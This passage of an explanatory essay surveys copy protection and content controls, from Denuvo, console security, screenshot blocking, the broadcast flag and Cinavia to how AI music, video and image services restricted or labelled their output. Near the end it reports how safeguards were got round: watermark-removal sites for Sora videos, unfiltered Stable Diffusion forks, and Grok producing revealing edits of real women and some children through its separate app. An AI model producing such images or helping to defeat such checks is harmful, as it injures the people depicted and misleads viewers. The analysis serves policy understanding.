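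Volckmann studied 86 games protected by Denuvo and released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, publishers rarely reveal weekly sales, so he estimated them from the number of user reviews and players. Games lost about 20% of their total revenue when a working pirated version appeared in the first week. Those cracked after six weeks lost about 5%, and those cracked after 12 weeks lost almost nothing.

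The loss fell from 20% to 5% in about five weeks, halving every two and a half weeks. At that rate it would be about 1% by week 12. A pirated version can only replace sales that haven't happened yet, and most games sell fastest when they are new.

Volckmann estimated that Denuvo protected 15% of a game's revenue on average, with a median of 20%. He saw little reason to keep it for more than three months. According to Heise's *Games*, he thought publishers could then remove it with minimal losses and perhaps win over buyers who dislike DRM.

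The comparison assumes that luck decided which games were cracked early. Volckmann checked qualities such as review scores and found little difference between games cracked quickly and the rest. But all 86 games had Denuvo, so he could measure what publishers lose when it is cracked but not what they lose by using it. Some buyers may refuse a game because it has Denuvo, and publishers also pay for the software. Research described in the Rotterdam School of Management's *Studie* suggested that players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it. The net gain is therefore probably smaller than 15%. It would shrink further if people learned to crack most new games in the first week, since Denuvo's value comes almost entirely from delaying cracks.

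The contrast with Zhang's result is smaller than it looks. Record companies locked downloads of songs that anyone could already copy from a CD, so the lock inconvenienced buyers without stopping people from copying the music. New games with Denuvo are not sold in an unlocked version, so a would-be pirate has to wait or pay.

### Consoles

Console makers have done better than most. They control which programs run on the machine and can require an update before anyone plays online. They can also ban an altered console from their online services, which takes away much of what its owner paid for.

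Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006 and resisted piracy for about four years. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, went more than ten years without a public method for playing pirated games. Microsoft also let owners switch the console into a mode for running programs they had written. This gave hobbyists, who had often been the first to break earlier consoles, less reason to break this one.

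Secure hardware can also have flaws that no update can repair. In 2018 researchers revealed one in a part of the Nintendo Switch's chip that can't be changed after manufacture. Nintendo fixed the flaw in new consoles, but couldn't fix the millions it had already sold. It could still control access to online play by banning their owners.

### When protection was worth having

Copy protection was most useful for products that earned most of their revenue early. If a game's protection stays uncracked for 12 weeks, the publisher has already collected nearly all the money that piracy could have taken. CDs earn more slowly, and Halderman and Felten expected a record company to get almost all of its revenue from a disc within three years of the sale. They suggested that a disc's copy protection software could switch itself off after a set date, which would make old discs safer at little cost to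 the label.

Copy protection took longer to break when the manufacturer controlled the hardware, most clearly on consoles. Frequent changes to the protection limited how much a single break could expose. Thousands of DVD films shared one encryption scheme, so breaking it exposed them all. Someone who cracks a Denuvo game still has to start work on the next one. Denuvo shows that such protection can be worth money even on an ordinary PC, where the owner controls the hardware.

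A convenient legal alternative reduced the number of people who wanted to break copy protection. The iTunes store competed with free music mainly by being easy to use, and it kept selling music after Apple removed the copy protection.

The AI service in the running example has only some of these advantages. It can update its app every week and offer casual users an easy way to share a labelled clip, which may be all that most of them want. But it doesn't control the phones people watch on. A fake video of a real person can also stay harmful for much longer than a new game keeps selling. It can do as much damage in its second year as in its first week, particularly if the person has just applied for a job or stood for election.

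## Can screenshots, recordings and cameras be blocked?

An AI company doesn't control its users' phones, but Google and Apple control much of what happens on them because they write the operating systems. The operating system displays every app and takes the screenshots, so it can leave an app out of them. Google lets Android apps request this, but Apple mostly doesn't offer it on the iPhone.

### What an app can ask of a phone

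Each app draws its own window, and the operating system combines the windows into the picture the user sees. A screenshot saves the combined picture, but Android blanks out any window an app has flagged as secure. Android Developers recommends the flag mainly as a defence against fraud, for instance when a malicious app takes screenshots in the background or a scammer persuades a bank customer to share their screen. According to the same guidance, the flag covers most cases but sometimes incorrectly detects whether a recording is in progress.

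Since Android 14, released in 2023, an app can also have Android report screenshots to it instead of blocking them. Google suggests that a messaging app could use this to warn one person that the other has taken a screenshot of their conversation. Android also notifies the person who took it. But the feature detects only screenshots taken with the phone's physical buttons.

iPhone apps have fewer options. In *App Review Guidelines 2.5.1 / 2.5.2*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of an app with private chats asked for an approved way to keep sensitive screens out of screenshots. An Apple engineer answered that apps had no public way to prevent them. An app can find out that someone has taken a screenshot, but only after the phone has saved the image. It can also find out that a screen recording has begun and cover its window, though whatever was on the screen at that moment may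 already be in the recording. Some apps blank out their screenshots by relying on a side effect of an unrelated feature, and the engineer warned that any system update could end this.

Encrypted films are an exception. When a streaming service uses Apple's own DRM, the film normally comes out black in screenshots and recordings on an iPhone. An AI service could send its clips the same way, but it would have to run a DRM system for every clip its users make.

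These restrictions work only if the operating system honours the app's request. If the phone's owner has altered the operating system, the flag may have no effect. The app can check whether the phone's software has been altered and refuse to play the clip if it has, but this also shuts out people who changed their phones for harmless reasons. Many services also have a website, and an ordinary web page can't set this flag. A clip is therefore only as secure as the least protected device on which the service will play it.

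If the service in the running example flags its Android window to block screenshots, a casual user who tries to screenshot the draft gets a blank image and probably gives up. Blocking matters less for the published version, since an ordinary screenshot includes the logo. Blocking can also hurt the person shown in the clip, who may need a screenshot as evidence when complaining to the service or the police.

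### Snapchat's disappearing messages

Snapchat became popular for sending photos and videos that vanished a few seconds after the recipient opened them. In May 2014 the company agreed to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived users about this.

Snapchat said messages would "disappear forever", but according to the FTC, recipients had several simple ways to keep them. Snapchat's own app deleted messages on time, but people could also log in through other companies' apps, which didn't. Users had downloaded those apps millions of times, and a security researcher had warned Snapchat about the problem. Snapchat also told senders it would notify them of any screenshot, but recipients with older iPhone software could easily avoid detection.

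Snapchat's servers sent pictures to any program that could log in, and relied on that program to delete them. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses includes this design flaw.

The settlement prohibited Snapchat from misrepresenting how well it protected users' privacy, and required a privacy programme that an independent professional would monitor for 20 years. It didn't require the company to make messages disappear. Snapchat's promise that they would disappear mattered because people decide what to send partly by what they think will happen to it. A timer that usually works can do more harm than no timer if it leads people to send pictures they would otherwise have kept to themselves. OpenAI assured Sora users that nobody could download a draft showing them, which was a narrower promise than Snapchat's because it didn't rule out a recording.

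### Signal and Windows Recall

In 2025 the encrypted messaging app Signal used a copy protection setting to protect users from Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the images in a searchable database. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, withdrew it after an outcry over security, and brought back a revised version a year later.

*By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), written by a member of Signal's staff, explains that Signal adopted the DRM setting film apps use because Microsoft hadn't given app makers a detailed way to control what Recall captured. With the setting on, Windows leaves Signal's window blank in Recall and every other screenshot program. This may stop some screen readers and magnifiers from working for people with poor eyesight, so users can switch the setting off after a warning.

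Signal's screen security setting protects messages only on the user's own computer. It doesn't stop the other person from taking a screenshot on theirs, according to Signal's help page *Screen Security*.

Signal could rely on the setting because the computer's owner wanted it and Microsoft had documented it. An AI service can make the same request of Windows, but the user may want the copy.

### The analog hole

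Even if every phone honoured every request to block screenshots and recordings, a user could film the screen with a second phone. The first phone's settings control only the copies it makes itself, and the light and sound that reach the second phone carry no instruction to block recording.

The phrase "analog hole" originally referred mostly to cables. DVD players and early digital television receivers sent the picture to the television as a varying voltage, without the encryption that had protected the digital version. A computer card could turn that signal back into a digital file. *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (von Lohmann, Doctorow and Schoen, 2002), a submission to the American broadcasting regulator, reported that such cards cost from about $40 and that a typical viewer couldn't see the loss of quality. Manufacturers have since dealt with much of this problem. HDCP protects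 the newer digital connections, and the Blu-ray licence ended analog video outputs on new players after 2013.

Software that can block screenshots and screen recordings can't stop someone from filming the screen with a separate camera. The main drawback used to be poor quality. Camcorder recordings made in cinemas were often dim and crooked, and they picked up the audience's coughing.

Filming a screen loses less quality than it used to. A high-definition frame has 1920 × 1080 pixels, about 2.1 million, while many phones record at 3840 × 2160, about 8.3 million. Even if the clip fills only half the width and half the height of the phone's picture, the phone records one pixel for each original pixel. Reflections, altered colours, stripes where the two pixel grids interfere, and background noise can still spoil the result. But film studios have treated such recordings as good enough for some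 purposes. In 2009 their American trade association showed the US Copyright Office a video of someone filming a television with a camcorder, to argue that teachers could get clips this way without breaking a DVD's encryption.

A film collector may reject a copy like that, but a person who wants to deceive or humiliate someone has less reason to. Social networks compress videos anyway, and a slightly rough recording may even hide small faults that would reveal a clip as synthetic. Recording quality matters even less for sound. For example, a telephone line removes most of the high frequencies from a cloned voice, however good the recording was.

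A camera pointed at the 20-second clip would record the logo but not the signed record of origin. (A camera that signs its own photographs will sign a photograph of a screen too.)

### The broadcast flag

If the first device can't prevent a copy, the remaining option is to make the second device block the recording or sharing of what it receives. American film studios tried to make this a legal requirement. Jack Valenti, head of their trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), told the Senate in February 2002 that a watermark detector could help "plug" the analog hole, and that this would need help from Congress.

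The studios made more progress with digital television. American stations broadcast it without encryption, so anyone with a receiver could watch. The broadcast flag was a short code in the signal that marked a programme as not for redistribution. In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, required every device made from 1 July 2005 that could receive digital television to recognise the flag. The FCC accepted that mass copying of these broadcasts wasn't imminent, but it feared that without the flag studios would keep their best programmes for pay television.

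Von Lohmann and his co-authors, who worked for EFF, had opposed the flag in their 2002 submission. They pointed out that it was only a label on an unencrypted signal, and that every receiver already in people's homes would ignore it. New receivers could ignore it too, because the technical standards were public. Two engineers with no experience in television had written a working prototype of a software receiver in less than a year. Even a receiver that complied with the flag would have an analog output that somebody could record from.

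The studios had conceded part of this. The MPAA told Congress in April 2002 that recorders could digitise analog signals "with complete disregard" for existing copy protection. According to von Lohmann and colleagues, Warner Brothers' chief technical officer also admitted that a flag rule would be ineffective against internet copying unless it dealt with analog outputs.

Another of EFF's arguments is out of date. EFF argued that file size was a better deterrent than the flag. A two-hour film in broadcast high definition took up about 17.5 gigabytes, which EFF calculated would take about 40 hours to download over a home connection of one megabit per second. At 100 megabits per second, the same download takes 23 minutes.

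The objection about lawful copying didn't depend on technology in the same way. American copyright law allows some copying without permission, under a doctrine called fair use, and courts decide each case on its facts. A television receiver can't detect why someone wants a copy. EFF listed uses the flag might prevent, such as e-mailing a short excerpt to a relative or moving a recording to a laptop to watch on a plane. It also argued that a similar rule written in 1972, based on court decisions of the time, would almost certainly have outlawed the home video recorder Sony introduced four years later.

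The studios answered that the flag was meant only to keep ordinary viewers from putting programmes online with one click. The FCC accepted this reasoning in its order, although the darknet argument applied to any popular programme.

Libraries and consumer groups took the FCC to court over the rule, and first had to show that it would harm at least one of them. Their example came from North Carolina State University, where the library helped a professor put short, password-protected clips from a talk show online for a distance course in Spanish. The FCC didn't dispute that this was lawful, and the flag would probably have prevented it.

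The libraries won on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the rule would have taken effect. Judge Edwards (2005) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* that Congress had let the FCC regulate television receivers only while they were receiving a broadcast. But the flag acted only after the broadcast had arrived. The court didn't decide whether the flag would have worked or whether it conflicted with copyright law.

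Two bills in 2006 would have given the FCC the missing authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*, but neither became law. The United States completed its switch to digital television in June 2009 without the broadcast flag, and the FCC removed the defunct rule from its regulations in 2011. Studios kept supplying programmes to free television in the meantime, which suggests that the FCC had overestimated the risk of studios withholding them.

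### A bill to close the analog hole

In December 2005, U.S. Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced the Digital Transition Content Security Act to close the analog hole. It would have required most devices that convert analog video into digital files to check for two signals.

The first signal, called CGMS-A, carried copying instructions in a part of the television signal that viewers don't see. Equipment could easily lose or strip these instructions, so the bill added a second signal, a watermark in the picture itself called VEIL, to show that the instructions should be present. If a recorder found the watermark without the instructions, it had to treat the instructions as removed and apply a strict limit. A recorder could keep recordings of the most restricted programmes for no more than 90 minutes.

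Felten, whose team had attacked SDMI's watermarks, reported in January 2006 that the company behind VEIL wanted $10,000 and a promise of confidentiality before it would show him the detector's specification. The public therefore couldn't check what the bill would require manufacturers to build. VEIL had been used before in toys that responded to television programmes, and Felten found no public evidence that it could withstand deliberate attempts to remove it.

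The bill died in committee. Like the flag, it had trouble with existing equipment and foreign manufacturers, but on a larger scale, because people also used video converters for home movies, security cameras and scientific instruments. It covered only video that arrived as an electrical signal, so it wouldn't have stopped anyone from filming a screen.

Extending such a rule to cameras would have been much more intrusive. A camera that refused to record marked video might stop working because a television was on in the background. In 2016 Apple received a US patent that described a camera switching off recording when it detected an infrared signal, for instance at a concert. Critics soon asked whether the police could use the same signal to stop people filming them. Apple hasn't put the feature in an iPhone.

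### Why copiers refuse banknotes

Copiers that block the copying of banknotes have had some success. By the 1990s, an office worker could produce a passable banknote on a colour copier, and central banks asked manufacturers for help. Many banknotes now carry a scattered pattern of small circles that some copiers detect. In 2002, Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that the common element was a group of five circles, which he named the EURion constellation.

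A group of central banks developed separate banknote-detection software, which it gives to makers of scanners, printers and image-editing programs without telling them how it works. Adobe built it into the 2003 version of Photoshop without announcing it. Customers discovered it when Photoshop wouldn't open pictures of banknotes. They also found that other programs still opened the same pictures.

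Central banks publish little about how many forgeries this software prevents, so the size of its effect is uncertain. Software in office copiers was never likely to stop professional counterfeiters, who use printing presses. But it does hinder many other people, and several features of money help it work.

Central banks design all genuine banknotes, so they can put a mark on every new one for copiers to detect. AI clips come from many companies, and also from people running open-weight models at home, who may add no mark. Copier manufacturers also lose almost nothing by blocking banknotes. Biddle and colleagues predicted that customers would avoid a device that played less than its competitors, but few people choose a copier based on whether it can copy money.

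Lawful copying of banknotes is uncommon, but American law permits colour pictures of them that are one-sided and either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the real size. An illustrator making such a picture can get the same refusal as a counterfeiter.

The largest difference is that a single recording of the 20-second clip could reach everyone. A forger with a good scan of a banknote still has to print each copy and hand it to a cashier, who may notice the wrong paper or a missing hologram. Stopping most amateurs therefore prevents most amateur forgeries, but it may not stop the clip from spreading.

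### Cinavia

The American company Verance developed Cinavia, a watermark for film soundtracks. Listeners aren't supposed to notice it, but a detector can find it even after someone has recorded the sound through a microphone in a cinema. It was therefore a way to address the analog hole without blocking the camera.

A Blu-ray player with a Cinavia detector checks the soundtrack for the mark while the film plays. One form of the mark is for cinema soundtracks. If the player finds it, the copy must have come from a cinema, so the player stops playback. Another form is for films sold on disc. If the player finds that one in a film without the disc's usual encryption, it treats the film as an unauthorised copy and mutes the sound.

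The detector reached homes because manufacturers need a licence for AACS, Blu-ray's encryption system, to make a legal player. From February 2012, that licence required new players to include the detector. SDMI had wanted something similar for music players, but anyone could build a player for unencrypted CDs without the record companies' permission.

Only players covered by the AACS licence had to check for Cinavia's mark. Phones, most streaming boxes and general-purpose video programs on computers don't need that licence to play an ordinary video file, so a copied film that went silent on a Blu-ray player would usually play normally on a laptop. Software companies also began to sell programs that they said could remove the mark. Then people moved from discs to streaming, and fewer copies were played on machines that checked for it.

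Cinavia made copied films less convenient for households that played them on a disc player, including some that had copied discs they owned. AI companies have no equivalent of the AACS licence to offer. Phone makers don't need an AI company's permission to play or record video, so a government would have to impose a similar requirement on them.

### Nudity blocking built into phones

The British government is preparing a similar law, though to protect children rather than to control copying. Under the plan, phones and tablets would prevent anyone under 18 from taking, viewing or sending nude images.

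The government first tried persuasion. *UK Wants All iPhones to Block Explicit Images Unless You Prove Age* (MacRumors, December 2025) reported that ministers had considered making the controls compulsory but decided against it for the time being. On 8 June 2026, ministers gave Apple and Google three months to act and threatened legislation if they didn't. On 8 September, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that both companies had made significant commitments, including some progress on blocking nude images instead of blurring them (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). But she said the proposals didn't match the scale of the problem, and announced a bill.

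The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) calls for devices to block nude images everywhere, including in the camera and in other companies' apps. The filter must be on from the start, and only adults who have proved their age may bypass it. The government's June announcement, *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, said the changes would apply to phones already in use as well as new ones. That would avoid the broadcast flag's problem with old equipment, at least for phones that still receive updates.

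Existing filters are narrower than a phone-wide block on nude images. Apple's Communication Safety feature is on by default for children who use its phones. It checks photos and videos on the device, blurs any that seem to show nudity, and offers the child advice and a way to contact a trusted adult. A child under 13 needs a parent's passcode to see the image, but an older child can view it after the warnings. The feature covers Apple's own messages and video calls, and some other apps when a child picks a photo to share. It doesn't stop a child from taking the picture. Google has its own warnings and parental controls, but as of September 2026 neither company blocked nude images across the whole phone, according to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* (2026).

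These filters use an AI model on the phone to estimate whether a picture shows nudity. Unlike Cinavia, they don't need a hidden mark, so they can also catch synthetic images, including those from open-weight models that add no watermark. But the model will make mistakes. The companies have raised the examples of holiday photos and a picture for a doctor, and a filter in the camera would have to judge such cases before the user took the photo.

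The government's evidence that a full block is feasible comes from SafeToNet, a British company whose HarmBlock software stops a phone from showing or filming nude images. The company's chairman called the software tamperproof, but the company sells it, and teenagers who want to get around the filter will test it much harder than a demonstration does.

Privacy specialists worry that this kind of filter could be used to look for other things. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called checking on the device "the least evil approach", but said it creates the infrastructure for scanning people's messages. The government says companies must introduce the filters without collecting any data. Even if they comply, a later government could ask for the same filter to recognise something else. The campaign group Big Brother Watch also objects to the age checks, The Next Web reported.

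The plan has some of the advantages that helped with banknotes. Apple and Google supply the software for most British smartphones, so the government needs only those two companies to cover most phones. Many parents also want the restriction and can help maintain it, much as Signal's users want theirs. A child being pressured to send a picture may have only one phone within reach, so a block could prevent the picture from being taken. A determined teenager could still borrow an adult's phone or use an old camera.

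It would do little about the 20-second clip, even if the clip were sexual. An adult who had proved their age could make a fake nude video of another adult, watch it and send it, because the filter would be off. It might keep the clip off a child's phone.

Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works* that Nandy told officials to start drafting the bill but gave no date for it. Ministers haven't decided which devices it will cover, and say they will reconsider whether they need it if the companies build the protections first.

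## What happened when AI services restricted what users could take away?

AI companies can't redesign their users' phones, but they can quickly change their own services. On 29 October 2025, the music generator Udio stopped letting people download the songs they had made with it. Other companies have capped downloads or added logos to videos, and one has made its logo optional. In most of these cases, paying customers and record companies influenced the company's next step more than people who got around the restriction did.

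### Udio's closed service

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Udio and its rival Suno in 2024 for copyright infringement. Universal alleged that some of Udio's songs closely resembled its classics. Newsday reported one example in which a prompt that included the words "tempting 1964 girl" produced a song with the same chords as The Temptations' "My Girl" and a very similar melody.

Udio disabled downloads immediately after settling with Universal Music Group in October 2025. The two companies agreed to launch a subscription service in 2026 where fans could remix songs by artists who had given permission. They said the existing product would stay open until then, with users' songs "controlled within a walled garden".

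A generated song that users download can end up on a streaming service, where it competes with Universal's recordings. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, later said that most artists and rights holders would be comfortable with the technology only in a highly controlled setting.

Many of Udio's users were furious, particularly those who had paid. On Reddit they accused Universal of taking away "our democratic download freedoms" and vowed to cancel their subscriptions. The Decoder's *Udio's copyright deal with Universal Music frustrates users* reported that Sanchez offered them free credits at an online meeting but promised no change of policy. That weekend Udio made a small concession. Users would have 48 hours, starting Monday morning, to download their past creations, according to an article carried by LexisNexis.

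Anyone who downloaded their songs during those 48 hours has ordinary files that Udio can't recall. After that, Udio could restrict downloads only of new songs and of old songs whose makers had missed the deadline. Udio probably lost little by this, since Universal mainly cared about what the service would become.

Nobody outside the company knows how many customers left. Newsday described an "apparent exodus", but its evidence was forum posts, which tend to come from the angriest users. Sanchez spoke of a "rapidly growing catalog" in a supplier's July 2026 press release, which gave no figures.

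The planned replacement is called Starstruck. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio's licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* relayed details that the research firm Water & Music reported from a private webinar in April 2026. Users would always start from a particular artist and song. For instance, they could have one artist's song performed in another's style, or write their own lyrics for a chosen artist's voice. The artist's side would own the resulting recording. The user would pay to make it and listen to it inside the app, and no one could export anything.

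Sanchez said Udio would enforce this by encrypting the streams to make copying harder, putting an inaudible watermark in every song, and keeping fingerprints so that streaming services could recognise and block uploads.

Encryption protects a song only until it plays, and sound is easier to record well than video. The watermark and the fingerprint help only when someone uploads a copy elsewhere and the company receiving it checks for them. Water & Music pointed out that Udio therefore depends on the rest of the industry to cooperate. None of these measures would stop a fan from keeping a recording to listen to privately, but such a copy harms the record companies much less than one on Spotify.

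*Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (Advanced Television, July 2026) reported that Udio had started encrypting songs with DRM that works with Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's systems. This use of DRM is unusual because many of the songs were made by the users it restricts. It may still help protect subscriptions, as it does for film services.

Universal and Udio had promised to launch Starstruck in 2026, but on 10 September ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) still described it as in development. By then Universal had also agreed to let Spotify offer AI covers and remixes as a paid extra. Spotify's more than 290 million paying subscribers already expect to listen inside an app, whereas Udio had to take files away from people who were used to having them.

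### Suno's download caps

Suno still lets users download songs, but since 3 September 2026 it has limited how many. Paying subscribers previously had no limit.

| Plan | Price per month | Credits for making songs, August 2026 | Downloads since 3 September 2026 | Commercial use of downloaded songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 50 a day | 7 in total | No |
| Pro | $8–10 | 2,500 a month | 20 a month | Yes |
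| Premier | $24–30 | 10,000 a month | 60 a month | Yes |

According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, each song a user saves counts as one download, regardless of how many times or in what formats they save it. That download also covers the song's separate instrument and vocal tracks. Unused downloads expire at the end of the month. The caps also apply to songs people made before September, even for customers who had paid for a year of unlimited downloads, and Suno told those customers how to cancel.

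Listening on Suno and sharing links remain unlimited on every plan. Someone who makes a birthday song for a friend can still send a link and may never notice the cap.

The cap limits access to the official file and its commercial licence, but the sound still reaches the listener's device whenever the song plays. Suno's new terms of service forbid users to record a song as it plays or otherwise save the stream, but Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* noted that the company hasn't said how it would detect this.

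A recording is good enough for someone who wants the song on a running playlist, but it doesn't give a café chain permission to use the song in an advertisement. Under the new terms, a subscriber can't sell, release or license a song without using one of the month's downloads on it, and remixes of other users' songs stay non-commercial even then. Suno can also control the licence more easily than the file, because it has a record of who downloaded what.

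The terms also let Suno add a watermark, fingerprint or metadata showing which plan a song came from and whether the user had properly downloaded it. If Suno does this and streaming services check, they could detect a recorded copy when someone uploads it.

Suno said in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) that the limits would "make it harder for bad actors to mass-export music". Some people generate songs in bulk, upload them to streaming services and use fake plays to collect royalties. Earlier that year, an artists' rights coalition had called Suno a "fraud-fodder factory".

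But Suno had agreed to most of this nine months earlier, when it settled with Warner in November 2025. Warner said in a press release that paid users would have monthly download caps and could pay for more, and that songs from free accounts wouldn't be downloadable. Suno's seven free downloads are slightly less strict than those terms.

Both reasons can be true. Warner has its own interest in keeping bulk-produced songs off streaming services, where they compete with its artists for royalties. But the agreement with Warner explains the caps better, because a company concerned only with fraud would have less reason to limit a hobbyist to seven songs for life or to sell extra downloads to anyone who ran out.

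The caps could nevertheless make fraud more expensive. Suno has usually charged five credits for a song, so a Pro subscriber could make and download 500 songs a month for $10, or two cents each. With 20 downloads, each downloaded song costs 50 cents. If a streaming service pays 0.3 cents a play (an assumed but realistic figure), a song has to be played about 170 times to earn back the 50 cents, up from about seven. That matters to someone who spreads fake plays thinly over thousands of songs to avoid attention.

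The large exception is Suno Studio, the company's production software, where Premier subscribers can download without limit because Suno didn't want to disrupt professional work. Suno may watch for abuse there, but the published cap doesn't prevent it.

No public figures seem to exist yet on whether bulk uploads fell after September. Any such figures would be hard to interpret because Suno released new models on 9 September, six days after the caps began. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, reported that Suno would retire all its older models, as it had agreed with Warner. Suno could do this because the models run only on its own servers.

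Universal still regards the caps as too weak. Its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, indicated in February 2026 that Suno's refusal to become a closed service was a key reason the two companies hadn't settled, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*. Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued that month for "open studios, not walled gardens". Suno's position gives users who are unhappy with Udio an alternative.

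### The moving logo on Sora's videos

OpenAI wanted people to share Sora's videos, so it allowed downloads and relied on labels. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published when the app opened on 30 September, said that every video would carry a visible mark and a signed record of origin, and that OpenAI could trace videos back to Sora with its own search tools. The visible mark on downloaded videos was a logo that moved around the picture, making it harder to crop out.

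The labels were partly meant to address deceptive videos that OpenAI's filters would miss. A filter can recognise nudity or gore from the video alone, but whether a video deceives anyone often depends on where it appears and what the caption says. OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers couldn't easily detect this kind of deception.

Within about a week, half a dozen websites offered to remove the logo. 404 Media tested three of them for *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and each removed the logo cleanly within seconds. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this predictable, since the same thing had happened within hours of earlier releases.

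A person with no editing skill could remove the logo from the 20-second clip by uploading it to one of these sites. The signed record and the hidden watermark are separate from the logo, but someone scrolling past the clip can't see either.

Unmarked videos soon found large audiences. A copy without the logo of a video in which a woman on a train proposes to a stranger collected almost five million likes on TikTok. Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, considered that video fairly harmless and suspected that accounts like the one behind it wanted the money TikTok pays popular creators. She also showed the reporters more worrying examples, including a child begging its parents for bail money and a woman saying that her polling place had closed.

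Even so, both Farid and Tobac thought AI companies should keep marking their videos. Tobac called a watermark "the bare minimum". It stays on videos made by people who don't care enough to remove it, and they probably make most of the synthetic videos that others see. But she also wanted social networks to check videos at upload and employ enough people to deal with what they found. Farid thought OpenAI's safeguards were decent but expected another company to release a similar model without them.

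A logo can help viewers judge both marked and unmarked videos, even if some synthetic videos lose it. Suppose a hypothetical site has 1,000 videos, 500 of them synthetic, and 400 of the synthetic ones keep their logo. Viewers can identify those 400 immediately. Of the 600 videos without a logo, 100 are synthetic, so an unmarked video has about a 17% chance of being synthetic, compared with 50% if no video had a logo.

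People who want to deceive will make sure their videos don't carry the logo. Viewers who have learned to look for it will then trust those videos more than if logos didn't exist. This is a reason to tell viewers that a missing logo proves nothing, but that is hard to get across while also asking them to look for logos.

OpenAI didn't answer 404 Media's questions and continued to mark most videos. Its biggest changes during Sora's short run were to what people could make. It restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from families and an actors' union, as described in AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

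On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the Sora app, which went offline on 26 April. Disney, which had agreed to license characters to Sora, said OpenAI was leaving video generation to focus on other priorities. There is no sign that the removal sites contributed to the closure. The closure stopped people from making new videos on Sora but left downloaded videos in circulation, with or without their logos.

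### Google makes its logo optional

Google instead let users remove the visible logo from images generated in its Gemini app. In July 2026 Josh Woodward, the executive in charge of the app, asked people what annoyed them most about it. Thousands replied, and the logo was among the ten most common complaints, according to Android Authority's *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026).

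People objected partly to the logo's appearance, since it sat in a corner and could cover something important. It also interfered with editing. In *Regression*, a developer named Lashari complained that when a marked image became the starting frame of a video, Google's video tool treated the logo as an object in the scene. The logo stayed in the shot and moved or warped from frame to frame. Google's earlier hidden watermark hadn't caused this problem.

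eWeek's *Google Launches Nano Banana Pro* reported that Google had already left the logo off images for Ultra subscribers, its highest-paying customers, because professionals needed a "clean visual canvas". The label therefore depended partly on price, although viewers need it just as much when the person who made the image pays more.

On 14 August 2026 Woodward announced that everyone could switch the logo off. The setting covers images, videos and songs, but is unavailable in countries such as China where the law requires a visible mark. Thurrott's *Google Gemini Users Can Now Hide Watermarks on Their AI Generated Media* (2026) listed the Gemini app and the video tool Flow as the first products to get it, with Google Search to follow. Google kept both the hidden watermark and the signed record. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026) quotes Woodward describing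 this as a balance between "creative control and safety".

The case for the change is fairly strong. People who wanted to deceive could already remove the logo, so the rule mostly inconvenienced honest users. Competitors had also stopped using visible marks, as ChatGPT had for its images, so users who disliked Google's mark could get an unmarked picture elsewhere.

Viewers used to learn from the logo that a picture was synthetic, without having to check. Now that users can switch it off, viewers may have to suspect a picture first and then ask Gemini or Google Search to check it. Someone comparing two photographs before buying a flat might do that, but very few people will do it for each picture in a social media feed. Some people who switch the logo off would never have bothered to remove it, and visible marks work best on that group.

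The effect of Google's decision depends on how many people change the setting. The logo stays on by default, and most people leave most settings alone, so the visible mark still has some value. But it now appears only if the person making the image hasn't turned it off.

### Restrictions in only one version of a product

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI and its partners released in August 2022, was among the first powerful open-weight models. The released program included two safeguards: a filter that withheld finished pictures if they seemed sexual, and an invisible watermark identifying pictures as machine-made.

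The model made the picture, and a separate program around it then ran the filter and added the mark. Other programmers soon wrote their own programs for the same model, many with more features and without the safeguards. People who downloaded those without safeguards had no filter to bypass.

Researchers at ETH Zurich reverse-engineered the filter and reported in October 2022 that it covered sexual content but not violence or gore.

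Stability AI then moved the restriction into the model. For version 2, released in November 2022, it removed most sexual images from the training data so that the model would be bad at producing them whichever program ran it. Users complained that it had also become worse at drawing ordinary people. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, trained with a less strict filter. Anyone who disliked both versions could keep using the original, which Stability AI could not withdraw.

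The original safeguards probably affected people who used the program as published. For example, they could prevent a nude image from accidentally appearing on a shared screen.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had a similar mismatch in January 2026, even though its model ran on xAI's servers. People could use Grok inside the social network X or through a separate app and website. At the turn of the year, many X users asked it to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly below the original photograph.

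On 9 January X limited image requests in public replies to paying subscribers. Reporters found that people could still edit images in the separate app without paying. On 14 January, with regulators in several countries already asking questions, X announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. Reporters again found that the separate app would do it, and that they could post the results on X.

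The limits on X were server-side controls, but they failed because xAI had applied them to only one of two ways to use the service. To cover both, xAI would have had to refuse the request at a point that every version of Grok shares, or apply the same rule to each version.

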